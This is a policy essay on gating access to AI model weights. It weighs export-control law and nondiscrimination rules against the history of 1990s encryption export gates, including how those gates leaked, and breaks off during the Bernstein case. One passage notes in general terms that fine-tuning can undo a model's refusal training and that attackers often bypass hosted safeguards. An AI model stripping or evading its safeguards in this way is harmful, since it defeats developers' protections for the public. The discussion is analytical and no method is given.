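# Gated access to powerful model weights: export controls, nondiscrimination rules and the evidence on identity checks

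## What gated model weights are and which rules bear on them

Gated release means giving an AI model, or the use of one, only to people or organisations that pass a check. The check can range from entering an email address in a form to obtaining a government licence. Gated release falls between publishing the model for everyone and keeping it inside the company that made it. Developers and governments use it when they fear that a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, but still want researchers and businesses to have it.

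Gated access often restricts who can obtain a file of model weights. An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. Its design, or architecture, fixes the operations and their order, and the weights are the numbers that set how heavily each result counts. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that the weights are meaningless before training. Engineers then feed the model large quantities of data while an algorithm repeatedly scores its outputs and adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. Architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, so the weights are the part worth stealing. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing and avoids the expense of training, which is hundreds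 of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

### Why nobody can take a download back

Suppose a developer finds, a month after release, that its model will explain how to make a nerve agent. If the model is hosted, meaning that it stays on the provider's computers and users only send it requests, the developer can respond the same day. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, lists the developer's options: update the safety filters, revoke someone's access, watch for suspicious patterns of use, or shut the system down. None of these works on a copy that someone has downloaded. The developer can post a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it, and those who want to make a nerve agent have the least reason to do so.

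Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the official copy of a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual misusers. A determined misuser will look for a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

The holder of the weights can also change them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a short round of further training on harmful examples (fine-tuning) can undo that work. Only one person has to do this, because the altered version can then circulate like any other file. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese model developer Z.AI produced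 the framework jointly. It also notes that after release, the developer cannot see how people use the model or trace misuse to a particular user.

A developer cannot undo the open release of a model's weights. This is an argument for starting with a gate whenever the risks are unclear, since the developer can still release the weights openly later.

### The range of release options

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to download. A model is "open-weight" if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence says about use. "Open source" is a narrower term that usually implies a licence with minimal conditions. Meta's Llama models, for instance, are open-weight but come with restrictive terms and no training code. The table below uses a different division because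 none of the seven levels covers releasing weights only to approved people.

| Release option | What the user gets | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Nothing | All use, since it is internal | All use |
| Hosted | Answers, through an app or a programming interface | Requests, outputs, account details | A request, an account or the whole service |
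| Hosted with vetting | Answers, after a check on the applicant | The same, plus whatever the check established | The same, plus applicants who fail the check |
| Weights to approved recipients | The file | Who received the first copies | Applicants before the transfer; afterwards only legal action against those who break the terms |
| Weights behind a click-through form | The file, after entering details and accepting terms | What the applicant typed | The official download page, and legal action if the applicant is findable |
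| Fully open | The file, often with code and data | Download counts at best | The official download page |

The big difference in this table is between hosted access and any transfer of the file. Sending weights to forty approved laboratories is stricter than selling accounts to the public, but only until the transfer. The developer gets one decision per laboratory, whereas the operator of a hosted service can decide afresh at every request. Control over hosted models is far from complete, since Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, but the provider at least has a chance to notice and respond.

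### What a gate can check

A gate may be based on an applicant's identity (a name and supporting document), affiliation (an employer or sponsor), nationality, or purpose (the intended use of the model). A gate based on any combination of name, document, employer and nationality is an identity gate.

These checks can produce different results for the same person, as two cases in BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* show. Both concern an Indian national with ties to an Indian organisation on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign bodies that need special permission to receive exports. In the first case, the person has left the organisation and wants a job at a US company. The company may hire them, and needs an export licence only for technology that would need one for India anyway. In the second case, the person is on sabbatical and still on the organisation's payroll. The company then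 needs a licence even for technology it could send to India without one, because BIS treats disclosure to the person as disclosure to the organisation.

BIS determines nationality by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain as British. If the position is unclear, officials look at family, professional, financial and employment ties. The nationality rules don't apply to US citizens, green-card holders or people with refugee or asylum status. These rules sort people by legal status, which is at best a rough proxy for loyalty.

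Purpose is the hardest of the four to verify, because the main evidence is usually the applicant's own word. US export rules rely partly on such statements for internet downloads of certain encryption products. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, adequate precautions include a system that checks whether a request from outside the United States, Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom comes from a foreign government's internet address. The applicant must also affirm that the software is not for a government user. The address check would stop a civil servant applying from a ministry's network, but the same person could get the software by applying from home and making a false statement.

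An identity check identifies a person who can be questioned later, and some people will behave better because they know this. The check alone does not establish intent, since people with genuine passports and clean records commit crimes and many people with weak paperwork have honest uses for a model. It also reveals little about ability. Zhang proposes that developers describe potential attackers by their technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time, and a name and date of birth establish none of these.

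### Openness, equal treatment and export control

A developer that builds a gate faces three demands, and they conflict.

Advocates of open access want weights released to everyone, partly because some research on how models work inside requires them. A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, and speakers of small languages can adapt a model that its maker would never adapt for them. Tse and colleagues also cite the benefits of outside scrutiny of developers' claims and a wider spread of power over the technology. Gating access puts some of these benefits at risk, and the burden is likely to fall hardest on applicants without a well-known institution behind them.

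Nondiscrimination rules limit how far an organisation may sort people by nationality or national origin. These rules have long caused friction with export controls. In a BIS FAQ, an employer points out that licence applications require citizenship and country of origin, but employment rules forbid it to ask staff for this information. BIS replies that the information normally comes from résumés or company background checks and that its regulations do not govern employment, leaving the employer to reconcile the two sets of rules.

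Export controls may require the same sorting of recipients that nondiscrimination rules restrict. The relevant American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces and which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Apart from listed exclusions, they apply to all such items in the United States, those of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with US technology. BIS cautions that an item can be "subject to the EAR" and still need no licence. Other provisions determine whether it needs one, based on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how it will be used.

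"Export" also has a broad meaning. It includes both sending a file abroad and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations call the second a deemed export and treat it as an export to that person's country. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release, so an engineer in California who shows a controlled design to a foreign colleague may have exported it to that colleague's country. BIS's justification is that nothing discloses technical know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. The deemed export definition excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, so whether it covers model weights depends on how BIS classifies them. The agency's January 2025 rule listed the weights of the most advanced closed models as technology.

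### The published exclusion

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover unclassified technology or software that has been "published". Under the current eCFR text of *§ 734.7 Published*, this means it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through posting on a public website.

When BIS last overhauled this definition, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the posting brief, and another warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the provision and confirmed that published material is outside its control. In the accompanying Q&A, also titled *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS explained that the EAR do not reach technology "made public by the transaction in question",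 so the act of publishing is not controlled either.

Oddly, this means the EAR can restrict a cautious release of model weights more than an open one. A developer who posts a powerful model for anyone to download and redistribute has published the weights, so the EAR do not apply. If a more cautious developer sends an equally powerful model to forty vetted laboratories, each of which promises not to pass it on, the weights are not published. Every transfer to a laboratory abroad is then an export, and every foreign researcher at an American laboratory may be the recipient of a deemed export. If the weights are on the control list, the cautious developer needs licences or an exception from them.

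BIS applies the same logic in its answers on research. If a scientist withholds part of a result because of security concerns, only that part becomes subject to the EAR.

Sources differ on whether weights behind a click-through form count as published. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)*, a definition for its staff, describes a public website as one "with no access controls", which would seem to rule out a form. In *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the law firm WilmerHale reads the January 2025 rule as leaving many open-weight models uncontrolled, "depending on the terms of their license". BIS has been more lenient in comparable settings. It treats a library with security checks at the door as open to the public, and it does not count copyright as a restriction on dissemination. Even an invitation-only conference can count as open if it selects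 attendees for scientific competence and lets them take notes. By analogy, weights behind a form that admits everyone who completes it might still count as published. A ban on passing the weights on would probably undermine that status, and a form that rejected people for their nationality would be hard to call open to the public.

The exclusion is sensible because a licence requirement achieves little once anyone can download the file. BIS relied on that reasoning in 2025 when it left open weights uncontrolled. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert them, and added that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks "for now". Regulators can revise the exclusion. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, as do computer files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm.

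The oddity has no practical effect for most models, because no licence requirement applies to them. It matters for the most capable models, which are also the ones developers most want to gate. Hosted access avoids much of the problem because the weights never move, and the 2025 rule put no new limits on it. Nationality rules can still restrict hosted access, however. A US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two models made by the American developer Anthropic.

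### Marginal risk and five questions for any gate

Whether a gate is worthwhile depends partly on the model's marginal risk, meaning the harm its release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. Zhang gives an example from August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge in hazardous biology, but open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. A gate on gpt-oss-120b would therefore have kept little from anyone willing to download one of those models.

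Marginal risk is hard to measure because it depends on which alternatives count and how well a given attacker could use them. A developer that considers only the marginal risk of its own release will also miss the cumulative risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each adding a small, acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase.

Five questions combine these considerations, and they apply equally to a bank that checks its customers and a laboratory that checks the people who download its model weights.

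1. Whom does the gate stop at the door? The number of refusals is weak evidence, since it includes honest people and leaves out anyone who got in under a borrowed name. Better evidence would show that people with harmful plans failed the check or never applied.

2. Does the item leak afterwards? For weights this is close to decisive. BIS treats a single diversion as potentially permanent, and sees some risk even when the recipient is a vetted organisation in an allied country.

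3. Does a substitute exist? If a comparable product is available from a supplier beyond the control's reach (export lawyers call this foreign availability), the gate mostly redirects demand. It may still buy time. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a gate around a leading closed model could be expected to buy months.

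4. Does the gate help to trace or deter? A record of verified users can help investigators and frighten off opportunists even if it stops nobody at the door. It is worth much more with hosted access, where the provider can connect a name to a request, than with weights, where the record ends at the first download.

5. Whom does it wrongly exclude? This covers people without the right documents, passport or employer, and also those who never apply because the process looks too slow or intrusive.

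A poor answer to the second or third question can cancel a good answer to the first, because a refused applicant with bad intentions will use a leaked copy or a substitute instead. An honest applicant who was refused may be unwilling to use a leaked copy, and so can remain without the model even after the gate has stopped protecting anyone.

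## Export controls on encryption in the 1990s

The United States tried gated downloads of sensitive software in the 1990s, when its law restricted the export of encryption software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Anyone who wanted to give the software away online needed a way to tell Americans from everybody else. Much of the surviving record of these gates comes from the Cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for programmers and activists who wanted strong encryption to be available to everyone. They tested the gates, compared results and gladly announced leaks. They were not neutral, but staff from MIT and the browser company Netscape joined the same discussions and supplied many of the details.

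### Munitions and 40-bit keys

Until late 1996 the US government regulated strong encryption as a munition. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes these controls, which were imposed under the Arms Export Control Act. Exporters needed permission from the State Department, which administered the controls through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

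The United States restricted encryption exports mainly to protect its signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study for Congress, describes a conflict between signals intelligence and the security needs of American businesses. An agency that intercepts foreign communications benefits from weak encryption everywhere, not just among people it already suspects.

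According to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the State Department would not approve exports even of products that used DES, the US government's own standard cipher, apart from isolated exceptions such as some banking uses. In 1992 the department reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association that eased the rules for the ciphers RC2 and RC4 if the key was no longer than 40 bits. Software companies came to call this strength "export-grade".

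A 40-bit key is a string of 40 zeros and ones, so there are 2^40 possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker without a better method has to try them one at a time. In 1995, a determined researcher could use a group of computers to test a million keys a second. At that rate, trying every key would take about 13 days, and finding the right one would take half that time on average.

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. The same computers would need roughly 10^25 years to try them all. Even if they were a trillion times faster, they would need about 11 trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 88 bits beyond a 40-bit key multiply it by about 3 × 10^26.

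Attacks on 40-bit keys were practical. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, recovered the key to a test message encrypted with the international version of Netscape's browser. The search took about eight days on borrowed computers. Anyone outside North America who typed a credit card number into that browser was relying on the same 40-bit encryption.

### The slow relaxation

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered encryption products moved from the State Department's Munitions List to Commerce Department control, except for those designed for military use. According to *Encryption*, the Commerce Department's account of the policy, its Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) published the new rules on 30 December.

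The controls continued after the transfer. The government wanted companies to build "recoverable" products, in which someone other than the user kept a means of unlocking the data. Companies could export these with keys of any length after a single review. For two years they could also export products with 56-bit keys and no recovery feature, if they committed to developing recoverable ones.

The government eased the rules again in December 1998 and announced a much larger change on 16 September 1999. The resulting regulations of 14 January 2000 let companies sell strong encryption to most of the world. The remaining restrictions, listed in the Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), were a review before sale, reports after export, and licensing for sales to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and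 the 21st* (2000), Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, and Susan Landau describe the 2000 rules as the outcome of a long struggle between the computer industry and the government, and say that industry saw them as a victory. Court challenges by Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, who argued that the controls restricted free speech, had added to the pressure on the government.

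### How MIT distributed PGP

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files, and copies spread around the world. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in 1996. MIT began distributing a new version of PGP in May 1994, while the investigation was still open.

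Schiller's announcement, *MIT has released PGP 2.6* (1994), directed users to a server holding the instructions and licences. *Where to get PGP (correction on PGP 2.6ui)* (1994), a guide from the following month, lists the steps for downloading the program. A user read two licences, logged in to the server as "getpgp" and answered some questions. The server then displayed the name of a hidden directory, and the user had to disconnect and fetch the files from there before the name changed. Sullivan (1994), reviewing the program for the trade press, called this "a somewhat complicated process". Zimmermann (1994) noted that other sites already used such restrictions for other encryption software.

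The questions concerned export law and licensing, so a user could pass by giving the expected answers. The server also checked the name of the user's computer. In a January 1996 message, Jeffrey Schiller, MIT's network manager, explained that the name had to end in .edu, .com, .mil, .gov, .us or .ca, unless the computer was on a list of exceptions. The server could not verify citizenship, and companies anywhere in the world could register a .com address.

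This test turned away many Americans. Internet providers commonly used names ending in .net, and charities used .org, so their users all needed exceptions. Schiller was receiving about 20 requests for exceptions a day and handling them in his spare time. People whose computers had no registered name could only get PGP by email from Schiller, who was too busy to send it. Even Canadians had to wait at first. Abelson, Schiller and colleagues (1994), in *Questions and Answers about MIT's Release of PGP 2.6*, said MIT was still taking legal advice about them. A later version of MIT's download page offered PGP to US citizens in the United States and Canadian citizens in Canada.

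Copies of MIT's PGP were abroad within weeks of its release. MIT put out a test version, PGP 2.5, on 9 May 1994. By 8 June, Adam Shostack (1994) could point mailing list members to a server at the University of Milan that held PGP 2.5 and several versions of 2.6. Some of the 2.6 files may have been a variant written outside the United States, so his message is firm evidence only for 2.5. By 14 August, *Where to get the latest PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) FAQ* (1994) reported that MIT's own 2.6 was available from foreign sites despite MIT's best efforts, and that using it there was legal in most countries. The legal risk therefore fell on whoever exported the file, with very little for anyone who downloaded it afterwards.

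MIT had also made the leak less important by publishing PGP's message format without restriction. Abelson and colleagues told foreign users that a simple change to PGP 2.3a, a version developed outside the United States, would make it compatible with MIT's version. The gate restricted only MIT's edition, so foreign users could make a compatible one without any export from the United States.

The same thing happened three years later with PGP 5. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported in 1997 that MIT's page for the software would try to block foreign downloads, and that a copy was already on a server in the Netherlands.

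### Netscape's download form

Netscape produced the leading web browser of the mid-1990s in two versions, one with 40-bit encryption for worldwide use and one with 128-bit encryption for the United States. In July 1996 it began offering the stronger version online. *Weekly Dispatches from the Internet Front* (1996), a trade newsletter, reported that approval for online distribution followed months of talks and covered US citizens and residents.

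Netscape collected more personal information than MIT did. Applicants had to give a name, address, email address and telephone number. When a mailing list member asked why, Jeff Weinstein (1996), a Netscape engineer, replied that the State Department had given MIT permission under an older policy. He said that to get its own permission, Netscape had to collect these details and keep them in case investigators wanted them. A notice beside the submit button said that Netscape logged all submissions and that false statements could violate ITAR. Weinstein also said the company would go to court to resist a demand for the entire list of applicants.

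The software compared parts of the form with each other and with a commercial address database. Weinstein explained that it checked, for example, whether the state existed and whether the ZIP code belonged to it. It did not check whether the named person lived at the address. When Junger, the law professor who challenged the controls in court, entered a New York area code with a Cleveland address, the server rejected the form.

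Knowledgeable users had less trouble getting the browser. DCF (1996), a list member, obtained it by entering an accommodation address in New York (one that receives mail for people who live elsewhere). Shostack was legally entitled to the software but didn't want to give an unlisted telephone number, and got it by entering a ten-year-old address. Netscape's log, which existed to help investigators, therefore contained a false entry from a legitimate user.

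The stronger browser was on foreign servers by the end of July, probably within days of its release. List members were discussing the download on 15 July. Lucky Green (1996), replying to Junger's message of 18 July, said the browser was already available from "the usual free-world FTP sites" and suggested going there next time.

These copies may not have come through the form. Netscape had sold the 128-bit browser in American shops for about a year, according to an exchange that Weinstein joined in October 1996. One buyer said that nobody had asked for a passport. Another list member described a handbook with the strong version on its disc and a small yellow "NOT FOR EXPORT" tag on its back cover. Buyers had carried earlier retail copies to Europe. Tom Paquin (1996), another Netscape employee, acknowledged that the company also made occasional errors in its own distribution, which it reported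 to the State Department and tried to clean up.

David Sternlight (1996) defended the gate on the same mailing list. He expected copies to leak, but argued that they would be illicit and stay out of the mass market. He wrote that the government had designed the safeguards for the great majority of overseas users, not "the odd clever hacker and his friends". This is a fair account of what the form could do, because most people installed the browser their computer shop, bank or employer gave them, and abroad that browser had 40-bit encryption.

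Microsoft opened a similar gate on 13 August 1996. In *Microsoft Delivers State-of-the-Art Web Security*, Microsoft (1996) said that users would complete an online affidavit and that the company would check whether their request came from inside the United States. Neither step established citizenship. Four days later, Lou Zirko (1996) was downloading Netscape's browser without difficulty but had not managed to get Microsoft's 128-bit version or met anyone who had.

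The burden on American users lasted for years. In *OT* (1998), a message to a Debian mailing list, a user explained that Netscape's version with strong encryption was available only to people who filled in forms, and only in a build that did not suit the user's system. The suitable build was on an open server, but with 40-bit encryption. Some users presumably went without good security because of the extra step.

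*Netscape, 128-bit export* (Glenn, 1997) relays Netscape's June 1997 announcement that the Commerce Department would let it export a browser with 128-bit encryption. Anyone in the world could download the browser, but the 128-bit encryption worked only when the user connected to a certified bank. Access to it depended on the purpose of the connection, not the user's nationality. This protected online banking for people whom the download form would have refused, but left most of their other traffic with weaker encryption.

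### Exporting PGP on paper

The controls restricted the export of encryption programs on disk, but allowed the export of the same programs' source code, the text that programmers write, if it was printed in a book. PGP's supporters made use of this difference.

MIT Press published the source code of PGP as a book in 1995. The foreword warned that exporting the book might be illegal, but Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, observed that international booksellers were ignoring the warning. Hortmann, a mathematician in Bremen, was interested in scanning the book to produce a legal copy of the code outside the United States.

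The company Zimmermann had founded then printed PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages. Activists bought the books and took them to Norway, where Ståle Schumacher ran an international PGP website. They scanned the pages and used character-recognition software to turn them back into computer files. A single wrong character can stop a program from working, so volunteers proofread the files. Antonomasia (1997), in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, put the number of volunteers at about 80. Financial Cryptography (2008) quotes an account of more than 70 people working for over 1,000 hours.

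The next edition took two people about 100 hours to scan and proofread. Camphausen (1998), in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*, asked Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University how Nijssen and Schumacher had finished PGP 5.5 between Christmas and 5 January. Nijssen credited a scanner with an automatic page feeder, which handled about 10,000 pages without a misfeed, and books that were much better suited to scanning. The publisher had switched to clearer fonts, printed visible marks for spaces and tabs, and supplied a tool for repairing scanning errors.

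Within a year, evading the controls legally took about a tenth of the effort. The law's distinction between paper and disk had little to do with preventing foreigners from getting the program. Activists could already have used the leaked copy in the Netherlands, but they went to this trouble because they wanted a lawful copy that companies could use openly.

### Counting foreign encryption products

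Foreigners could also write their own encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey for George Washington University, found 805 hardware and software encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Development was spreading to more countries, and the survey found especially fast growth in email and private-network products.

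The total of 805 includes weak products as well as strong ones. In the executive summary, the researchers identified at least 167 products with strong ciphers such as Triple DES and IDEA, about a fifth of the total and far more than a buyer needed.

In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated a 1999 survey at a time when governments were again considering limits on encryption. Schneier had asked readers of his blog to submit products. The survey found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source (Help Net Security, *Government-mandated crypto backdoors are pointless, says report*). Very few products from the 1999 list were still on the new one.

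The numbers are rough. Harvard's summary gives 587 suppliers, while the press release, *International Encryption Product Survey Finds 546 Non-US Products from 54 Countries* (2016), gives 619. The two teams also collected their lists in different ways, and software changed greatly between the surveys, so the fall in foreign products from 805 to 546 does not mean that foreign supply shrank.

Schneier and colleagues conclude that the 1999 survey showed export restrictions doing "nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption worldwide, while harming American companies. A product count is not enough to support the first claim, because nobody knows how many products would have existed without the controls, and the list of 805 products does not show how many people used them. The survey does establish that a foreign buyer who wanted strong encryption in 1999 could get it without dealing with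 an American company.

Some of the foreign supply of encryption existed because of the controls. Four months after Netscape introduced gated access, a company in Jerusalem announced SecureScape, an add-on that gave foreign users of Netscape's browser encryption as strong as Americans had (announcement circulated by Farber, 1996, *Strong Encryption for International Versions of Netscape*). The company built the add-on on Australian code, so American law did not apply to it. Salon (2002) describes GNU Privacy Guard, a free replacement for PGP managed by programmers in Germany, as a response to US export restrictions.

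### What the controls delayed

The export controls were more successful at limiting the encryption ordinary people used than at keeping strong encryption from determined buyers.

A company that wanted to sell one product worldwide had to make its encryption weak enough to export. If it made two versions, it had to keep them apart, build each one for every operating system and control who could get the strong one. Small companies had good reason to make only the weak version. The National Research Council found that the controls had reduced the supply of strong products inside the United States, although American law put no limit on their domestic use. Diffie and Landau also examine how export control affected the use of privacy technology at home. The best argument that the policy worked on its own terms is that it kept strong encryption out of the default settings of popular software for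 most of a decade.

Foreign users of Netscape's browser waited more than four years longer than Americans for general access to the 128-bit version. American shops were selling it by about October 1995, but Netscape could offer it to foreign users for general use only after the January 2000 rules. InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* reports that the company then offered it in 23 languages. Leaked copies, SecureScape and the banking exception were available in the meantime, but they helped only users who knew about the problem or whose bank did.

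In 1996, the National Research Council recommended relaxing export controls on encryption but did not call for abolishing them. According to Tech Monitor, it wanted the government to allow easy export of products with 56-bit DES and to raise the limit as technology improved. It warned that foreign companies would fill the gap if American ones could not meet demand. It also opposed an immediate push for key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of each user's key.

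Its proposed limit would soon have needed raising. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, demonstrated a machine costing less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in under three days. Any limit based on technical strength has this problem, because the strength considered adequate keeps changing.

Diffie and Landau argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th and the 21st Centuries* (2007), a later version of their history, that the faults of encryption control are typical of export control in general. They think it concentrated too much on military security and gave too little weight to international commerce. People who valued the intelligence gained from weakly encrypted traffic would weigh this differently. The agencies do not publish what they learned from that traffic, so outsiders can assess the policy's harms much more easily than its benefits.

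### Export-grade options fifteen years later

The export rules caused security problems long after they had changed. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on a form of encryption that both support. Servers in the 1990s had to support export-grade encryption because foreign browsers had nothing better, and many administrators never removed it. In 2015 and 2016, researchers described three weaknesses, named FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that let an attacker exploit this leftover support against people with modern browsers.

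The first two involve the keys that computers use to set up a secure connection. These keys work differently from those in the 40-bit example and need to be much longer. Export-grade versions had 512 bits. In 1994, MIT's questions and answers had included a table of the work required to break keys of various lengths, which described 512 bits as "safe for a little while!"

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues described the FREAK attack in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). When they made it public that March, scans by the University of Michigan showed that about 26% of all servers for secure web pages, and about 37% of those with certificates that browsers trusted, still accepted export-grade keys of the relevant type. The attack also required a flaw in the visitor's browser, so not every connection to these servers was at risk.

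Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues reported the Logjam weakness in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) and found it on 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains. In *DROWN* (2016), Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues studied an obsolete security protocol that included 40-bit export ciphers. They estimated that 33% of all servers for secure web pages were vulnerable, and 22% of those with trusted certificates. About half of the vulnerable servers did not support the old protocol themselves but were exposed because they shared a key with a server that did.

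These percentages cannot be added together, because the same server may appear in all three and the researchers counted different groups. They also measure exposure, not actual attacks. The export rules were not the only cause, since software makers and administrators had 15 years to remove the old export-grade options. But those options existed only because the government had demanded them. The people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whom the policy was supposed to protect.

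### How far the comparison with model weights holds

Encryption is mainly protective. Criminals can use it to hide their messages, but most people use it to keep thieves out of their bank accounts, and people who cannot get it are less safe. A powerful AI model also has protective uses, such as finding software flaws before attackers do, but it may help someone cause harm directly. The 1990s controls are therefore not enough to determine whether restricting access to model weights is worthwhile. Keeping a few dangerous people from a weapons tool could justify far more inconvenience than would be reasonable for a web browser.

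Encryption software and model weights differ even more in how much a substitute costs to make. A competent programmer could write encryption software from a published description, which is why MIT could tell foreign users how to update their own version of PGP. A description is not enough to reproduce the weights of a leading model, because someone must also pay for the training. There were hundreds of foreign encryption products in 1999, whereas only a few organisations can train a leading model. A control on weights could therefore last longer than a control on encryption, provided that none of those organisations releases a comparable model openly. Some Chinese developers already release such models, as the later case of Kimi K3 shows.

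Model weights are most like encryption software in that they can be copied. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and a large model may fill hundreds of gigabytes, but anyone who has either file can duplicate it. They differ more in use, because a home computer could run a leaked copy of PGP but can't run the largest models.

The speed of the 1990s leaks is weaker evidence against a gate with few recipients. MIT and Netscape gave software to the American public based on unverified answers, and Netscape also sold it in shops. Only one of those recipients had to upload a copy for the software to leak. A developer that sends weights to forty laboratories under contract can verify each recipient and has far fewer suspects if a copy appears. The 1990s record does show that a gate open to everyone in a country is unlikely to keep a file inside that country.

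The encryption controls also did not achieve what an AI developer would want from a gate. Signals intelligence benefits when millions of people keep the weak default, even if a few thousand obtain something better. A developer whose model could help to build a weapon is mainly concerned with the few who make an effort. The encryption gates failed to stop people who wanted to get past them and held back only those with no particular interest in doing so. The same gates on model weights would mostly delay students, small companies and foreign hobbyists.

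The export-grade problem applies only partly to model weights. Weak encryption endangered users of strong encryption because their computers had to be able to communicate with older ones. A developer can publish a weaker model without making a stronger, gated one less secure. People with access only to the weaker model may still be worse off, particularly if they need it to defend their systems against someone with the stronger one.

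Finally, model developers can offer hosted access without releasing the weights, an option that MIT and Netscape lacked. Encryption has to run on the user's own machine to protect messages from everyone else, including the provider, which would otherwise see each message before encrypting it. Hosted access to a model is good enough for most customers, although they give up some privacy.

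## The encryption lawsuits and whether weights are protected speech

In their lawsuits against the encryption controls, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger argued that the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred the government from making people get a licence before publishing software. Their cases matter for model weights because a government that wanted to stop open releases would probably require a licence too. If weights are speech, courts would examine that requirement closely and might strike it down. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether weights are speech, so lawyers on both sides argue from cases about ordinary software.

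### Bernstein v. United States

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and later rewrote the code as instructions in English. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, it replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence for the paper, the code and the instructions, according to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), an opinion of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. After he sued, the department conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence. The rules also required him to register as an arms dealer, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented him.

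Snuffle was partly a protest against export rules that covered encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string that is hard to reverse. Bernstein wanted to show that this distinction was absurd, because a hash function could easily become the core of an encryption program. His code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

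A district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and, after the Commerce Department had taken over the controls, in 1997. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code, unlike a recipe, can control a machine directly, but Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program has compiled it into object code. She added that code's practical function does not remove protection from what it expresses.

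That made the licence a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. Courts rarely accept prior restraints, but the Supreme Court had set out conditions for licensing schemes in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time. A court must be able to review the decision quickly. The government must itself go to court and prove that it has good reason to suppress the material.

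The encryption rules met none of these conditions. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish within "a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision. Officials judged applications by whether the export suited US national security and foreign policy interests, which left them free to refuse almost anything.

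Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who want encryption code want to use it to encrypt messages and very few want to read it. He thought the rules targeted the code's encryption function, since they did not restrict printed articles. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to him, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

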